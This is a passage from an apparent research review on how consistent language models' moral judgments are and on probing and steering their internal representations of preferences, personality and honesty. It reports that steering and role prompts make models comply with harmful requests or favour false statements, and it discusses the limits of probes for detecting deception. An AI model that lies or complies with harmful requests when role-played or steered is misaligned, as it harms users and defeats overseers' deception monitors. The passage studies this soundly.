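Surface edits probably do change some verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat them as little more than noise because their flip rate of 7.5% is below the 8.3% of cases in which the three original runs disagreed. Those rates aren't directly comparable, because three runs have more chances to disagree with one another than one new run has to differ from the usual verdict. If each run rarely departs from the usual verdict, three runs disagree about three times as often as one new run departs from it. If a model is evenly split between two verdicts, three runs disagree 75% of the time, and a fourth differs from the majority 50% of the time. Running the original post once more would therefore change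 about 3% to 6% of verdicts (a third to two-thirds of 8.3%), and surface edits add roughly 2 to 5 points to that.

The last column of the table uses the same method. DeepSeek changed more verdicts than Claude both when the point of view changed and when nothing did. The estimated excess of changes with a new point of view over changes with none is about the same for both models.

Changing the point of view clearly affects verdicts, but perhaps not by the full 19 to 22 points, because the researchers also adapted their instructions to each format, and instructions alone can change a verdict. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts changed. For models that reason at length before answering, the figure was 19.4%. Both figures come from a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, which overrepresents verdicts that flip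 easily, such as "no one at fault", so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

The study has no human comparison. For one, people would need to judge some posts twice in the same words and others in two versions, with the same interval between sessions. Most existing surveys don't repeat questions in the same words. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* criticizes research on people's preferences about AI for asking each question only once, which can't show whether the answers would change on another occasion.

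### Is the human level the right bar?

If a model is going to replace a human adviser, it makes sense to ask whether it is at least as consistent. But the adviser may be a nurse or a judge, while the best data on human consistency come from online volunteers who earned a dollar a session for rating hypothetical sacrifices. A hospital should compare a model with its own trained staff on the cases they handle.

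Even with the right people for comparison, equal rates of inconsistency can have unequal consequences. Suppose 1,000 advisers each change their answers on 14% of cases from one week to the next. Their changes go in different directions and affect different clients. If one model does all their work and blames narrators more when they write in the third person, it puts every client who writes that way at a disadvantage, across millions of conversations. Anyone who discovers the pattern can exploit it repeatedly. But a developer who finds the fault can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with 1,000 advisers.

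A model's excess flip rate should therefore meet a stricter standard than its random changes. For a commitment such as never deceiving users, the human rate is irrelevant because the developer has promised something that most people don't achieve.

But a developer can also make a model's answers more consistent without improving its judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote competing arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it judged better. If reversing the order of two arguments changed the model's preference, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

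| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever side tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became much less sensitive to the order of the options, but it was about as likely as before to tell both sides of a conflict that they were right. It also became slightly worse at understanding fables. The study covers one small model, and the reward was for good arguments rather than for consistency itself. Still, a developer who tracked only sensitivity to option order would have wrongly concluded that the model's answers had improved.

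A model can seem consistent because it misses differences that matter, and a tester can check for this by including changes that should alter the answer. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked people and GPT-4o-mini to rate the morality of someone who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", then changed the phrase to "to shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.9 to +0.5, while the model's rose only from −3.9 to −3.8. A test that counted every change in rating as a failure would have scored the model as more consistent than the people.

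## Looking for one value inside the model

The ratings alone can't show why GPT-4o-mini judged shaving an elder almost as harshly as shaming him. The changed word may have had no effect inside the model, or its effect may not have carried through to the answer. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can check by recording what happens in the network as it answers. If honesty is a single trait in a model, they might expect to find one internal quantity that tracks honesty in every language, role and task, and that changes the model's choices when they alter it.

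### Probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every token, called activations. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, each list contains 5,376 numbers. Unlike the model's parameters, activations change with the prompt.

A probe is a simple formula that estimates something from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

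reading = (w₁ × x₁) + (w₂ × x₂) + … + b

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are weights that the researcher fits to examples, and b is a constant. The weights form a vector, which we can picture as a direction in the space of possible activations.

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Researchers test whether it does by steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the activations while the model is running. If adding an "honesty" vector makes the model more honest and subtracting it makes the model less honest, the vector affects its behavior.

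A test for a single trait combines the two methods:

1. Fit a probe to the model's behavior in one context, such as customer service.
2. Apply the same probe, with the same weights, in another context.
3. Check whether it predicts behavior there better than the model's behavior in the original context does.
4. Steer with the probe's vector in both contexts and see whether the choices change.

Without the comparison in step 3, a probe could appear to transfer just because the model behaves similarly in both contexts. If a model likes math problems both by default and when playing a mathematician, a probe that detects equations will predict its preferences in both roles.

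### A vector for preferences

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) carried out all four steps for preferences in general. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete, drawing from a pool of 6,000 that included real requests to ChatGPT, math problems and harmful requests. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for kayaks and asteroids. They then fitted a probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of the user's message, and called the probe's weights the preference vector.

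On new tasks, the probe's readings correlated with the utilities at .87 for Gemma and .94 for Qwen. The correlations were still .83 and .87 on topics left out of the fitting. Probes fitted to the output of a separate program that encodes a text's content did worse, so the preference vector captures more than a task's topic.

The probe's readings also changed when the task stayed the same but the model's preferences changed. When the prompt said "you adore cheese", the model chose tasks about cheese more often, and the readings for those tasks rose. Across many such prompts, the changes in readings correlated with the changes in choices at about .95.

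In a harder test, the researchers paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and supplied a compliant answer to each. Gemma's readings were 4.52 points lower for the harmful versions by default, but 1.15 points higher when the prompt described an evil character. The text-encoding program's readings stayed lower for the harmful versions in both cases. In Qwen, the evil character narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

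### From one character to another

Gilg and colleagues then used the probe to compare seven characters in Gemma: its default character, which they call the Assistant, and six others that they described in prompts, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil character.

The baseline was the correlation between two characters' own preferences. A probe that always predicted the Assistant's preferences perfectly, whichever character the model was playing, would match this baseline. The evil character's preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −.15, but the Assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +.24. Probes beat the baseline in all 42 pairings of one character's probe with another character's preferences. A useless probe with a correlation of zero would also beat a negative baseline, so it matters that the result for the evil character was positive.

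Beating this baseline is limited evidence, because a probe can do so even if its readings are the same for every character. Suppose the Assistant likes interesting tasks and dislikes harmful ones, while the evil character likes both. Suppose also that interest and harm are unrelated and matter equally. The two characters' preferences would then correlate at zero, but a probe that detected only how interesting a task is would correlate with the evil character's preferences at .71. A stricter baseline would predict the evil character's preferences from the probe's readings when the model is the Assistant. If readings taken while the model plays the evil character predict those preferences better, they must reflect something that changed with the character. The reversal in Gemma's readings suggests that they would predict better.

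The clearest result came from steering, in which the researchers added the preference vector to the activations for one task's text and subtracted it from the other's. At the strongest settings, Gemma chose the task with the vector added about 99% of the time and the task with it subtracted about 1% of the time. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The Assistant's vector also worked on the other six characters, moving their choices from about 5% to 95% on average, and could make the evil character choose harmless tasks. Steering had little effect on Qwen in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, even though Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's. It moved Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points at a strength similar to that used on Gemma, and by 5 to 17 points at much greater strengths.

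Gilg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model doesn't represent every character's preferences in exactly the same way. They applied probes fitted to one character while the model played another, leaving out the Assistant. On average, the readings correlated at .67 with the preferences of the character the probe was fitted to and at .43 with those of the character the model was playing. For example, a probe fitted to the mathematician and applied to the slacker would tend to match the mathematician's preferences more closely than the slacker's.

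Transfer was also less dependable when further training, rather than a prompt, created the character:

| Model | Character | Correlation with the default character's preferences | Default probe's correlation with this character's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Evil (prompt) | −.15 | +.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Secretly malicious (training) | −.14 | +.25 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | Sadist (training) | none reported | −.10 |

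A probe fitted to the sadist reached .71, so the sadist's preferences could be decoded, but not with the probe fitted to the default character. Gilg and colleagues suggest that characters' preferences may be more separate in larger models, but Qwen also differs from the other models in architecture, so size may not be the reason.

### Why a shared direction is not a shared value

The Assistant and the evil character can share a preference vector while preferring opposite things. Similarly, two diners with different tastes can mean the same thing by "delicious" when one writes it next to the steak on a menu and the other writes it next to the salad.

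Gilg and colleagues found that Gemma's readings were normally higher for true statements than for false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations. When the prompt described a compulsive liar, they were higher for false statements, by 1.84. The same vector predicted preferences in both cases, but the preference for truth had reversed. This counts against a stable value of honesty, at least when the model plays a liar.

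Steering with the preference vector therefore doesn't consistently make a model's values better or worse. On open-ended questions, it raised the evil character's average "evilness" rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. But it raised the Assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

The vector may be more useful for measurement. A tester could compare its readings for an honest and a dishonest option in many contexts. If the value is stable, the readings would favor the honest option in all of them, whereas the liar prompt would make them favor the dishonest one.

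### Vectors for particular traits

Other researchers have looked for something narrower than general preference. *From Representations to Behaviors* used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as the sum of a few "features" from a very large set. For each Big Five trait, the researchers took 500 pairs of reactions to the same situation, one typical of people high in the trait and one of people low in it. A feature that responds to only one reaction in a pair can't simply be detecting the situation. The researchers picked one feature for each trait that distinguished the reactions and also changed the model's answers when they steered with it. These features still distinguished the reactions after the reactions were thoroughly reworded.

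They then steered an 8-billion-parameter model with each feature while it gave advice in a separate set of situations. The table shows how often the model chose options typical of people high in the trait.

| | Feature subtracted | No steering | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
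| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

This is good evidence that some of the features influence behavior beyond the situations used to find them, although the one for openness had almost no effect. But the researchers found the features in written descriptions of how people react, not in the model's own choices, so a feature for kindness may have little influence on the advice the model normally gives. To test this, they could record the feature without steering the model and check whether it predicts when the model gives kind advice.

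In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. They recorded the model's activations as it answered other questions in character, then fitted vectors relating those activations to the characters' questionnaire scores. The vectors also separated adjectives for people high in each trait from adjectives for people low in it.

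Steering worked well when the model had to choose which five of ten statements about extraversion best described it. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the model's choices shifted steadily from introverted to extraverted statements. Half of the statements came from the questionnaire they had used to find the vector, so this was not a demanding test of generalization. When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering had no visible effect. It also seemed to have little effect on open-ended answers, though the researchers judged those only by reading examples.

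Gilg and colleagues' steering, by contrast, worked on every character they described in a prompt. The studies used different models and methods, but the aim of the steering may also explain the difference. Gilg and colleagues made one option more attractive to a character, while Frising and Balcells tried to change the character's personality, against an explicit description of it. The model could still have a general representation of extraversion, because the description may have had a stronger effect than the steering vector.

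### Distance from the default character

A developer may also want to know whether a model has left its default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a measure of this for three open models. They had each model answer questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. They subtracted the mean of these role averages from the model's average activations when it answered normally. The resulting vector, the Assistant Axis, points from role-play toward the default character.

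Lu and colleagues had other models play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default character when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional problems or pressed them about the nature of AI.

The researchers call this movement "persona drift", but their results suggest that much of it is a response to the latest message. The content of that message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. A model that has moved away may therefore return when the user asks about code again.

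Movement along the axis is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure any particular value. In another experiment, the researchers had a model reply in a role and then made a harmful request. The farther the reply was from the default character, the more often the model complied (absolute correlations of .39 to .52). But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, and the demon gave more harmful replies, so a model can leave its usual character and still keep its values.

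Lu and colleagues also tested adding just enough of the vector to restore a model's reading on the axis whenever it falls below a minimum. With a minimum of 10, for example, they would add 3 to a reading of 7 and leave a reading of 12 alone. In two of the models, this cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. They chose the best of many settings using these same tests, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

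### Features that respond to the word "morally"

A probe or feature can also appear to represent a value because of a word in the prompt. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this with pairs of short phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, while others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of the evidence, or described things such as a good or bad harvest. The researchers asked models to complete each phrase with and without the word "morally" at the end.

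Researchers examined features in seven models. These features had seemed to respond to moral content, but they also responded to phrases with no moral content, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", at 70% to 99% of the level they reached for moral phrases. When the researchers removed the word "morally" from the moral phrases, the response fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level, which shows that the features were mostly detecting the word.

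Liga and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in 14 models. They had already found ten heads in each model that changed its moral answers. These heads seem to contribute to evaluation in general, because their relative contribution was the same for judgments of manners, prudence, taste and evidence as for moral judgments (ratio 1.00, 97.5% interval .92 to 1.07). Disabling them weakened the models' preference for the better phrase by a median of 23% for moral pairs and 28% for the other four kinds.

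The models represented morality as a category, and this had a small effect on their judgments. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction linked to moral words weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11% and weakened other preferences less or not at all. So a specifically moral quantity may exist, but a researcher who looked only for components that change moral answers would mostly find ones that aren't specific to morality.

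A probe meant to detect honesty might instead respond to words such as "truthful", or to anything the model rates as good. Researchers therefore need examples of honesty and deception that don't use such words, and comparison examples in which the better option is more polite or prudent but no more honest.

### Different vectors, same behavior

Even a probe that avoids these problems may not have found *the* representation of a value, because different vectors can fit the same data equally well. Suppose one activation is 1 when a reply is honest and 0 when it is deceptive, and another is 1 when a reply is formal and 0 when it is casual. If all the honest replies in the data are formal and all the deceptive ones are casual, a probe that reads only the first activation makes the same predictions as one that reads only the second. The two probes' vectors are at right angles, but we can't tell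 from the data which one tracks honesty. The probes would make different predictions for a casual honest reply, so testing a probe in new contexts can help reveal what it tracks.

Steering has a similar ambiguity. If two vectors differ only in a part that has no effect on later layers, adding either one changes the model's behavior in the same way.

Gilg and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma. They removed the preference vector from the activations and fitted a new probe to what remained. The new probe predicted preferences for similar tasks almost as well as the original but, unlike the original, did not generalize to new topics. When they removed the vector while the model was choosing, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same. So adding the vector can control choices that Gemma can also make without it. The researchers therefore claim that a preference vector exists, but not that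 it is the only one.

This limits what a comparison of vectors can show. The seven characters' preference vectors pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of .09 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). But each character's probe still predicted the others' preferences to some extent, so Gilg and colleagues rightly give more weight to the predictions than to the angles.

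### What would support the claim of one trait

A researcher would need several results to make a strong case that honesty is one trait of a model. A probe fitted to the model's honest and deceptive choices in customer service would have to predict its choices in other languages, roles and agent tasks without refitting. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than those based on the model's customer service behavior or on a probe that reads only the text. The probe's readings would also have to favor honesty in each context, since the preference vector transferred even to characters with opposite preferences.

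Adding the honesty vector should then make the model more honest in the new contexts, while adding a random vector of the same size should not. The honesty vector should affect politeness and task preferences much less; otherwise, the researcher has probably found a general vector for approval. If removing the vector also made the model less honest, that would be evidence that the model normally relies on it. A model that makes the same choices after the removal could still have the trait, because it may represent honesty in several ways at once.

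A probe's failure to transfer is harder to interpret. The model may have separate dispositions in the two contexts, or the probe may have learned a feature specific to the first context, such as formality. The activations may also represent the same value differently when the model works in another language, or the value may be spread across several connected quantities, as in Mischel and Shoda's theory.

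If a probe fails in a second context, the researcher can fit a new one there. If the new probe works, the information is present and the original probe missed it. The researcher can also fit a probe to several contexts together and test it on one they left out. When Gilg and colleagues fitted probes to four characters instead of one, using the same total number of tasks, the average correlation with a new character's preferences rose from .49 to .71. A researcher who fits a probe to only one context may therefore underestimate how much the contexts share.

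A model that is honest in every context behaves consistently, even if no probe transfers between contexts. The probe's failure to transfer would then matter mainly to a developer who planned to use it to detect deception, because the probe might miss lies that the model tells in a different role.
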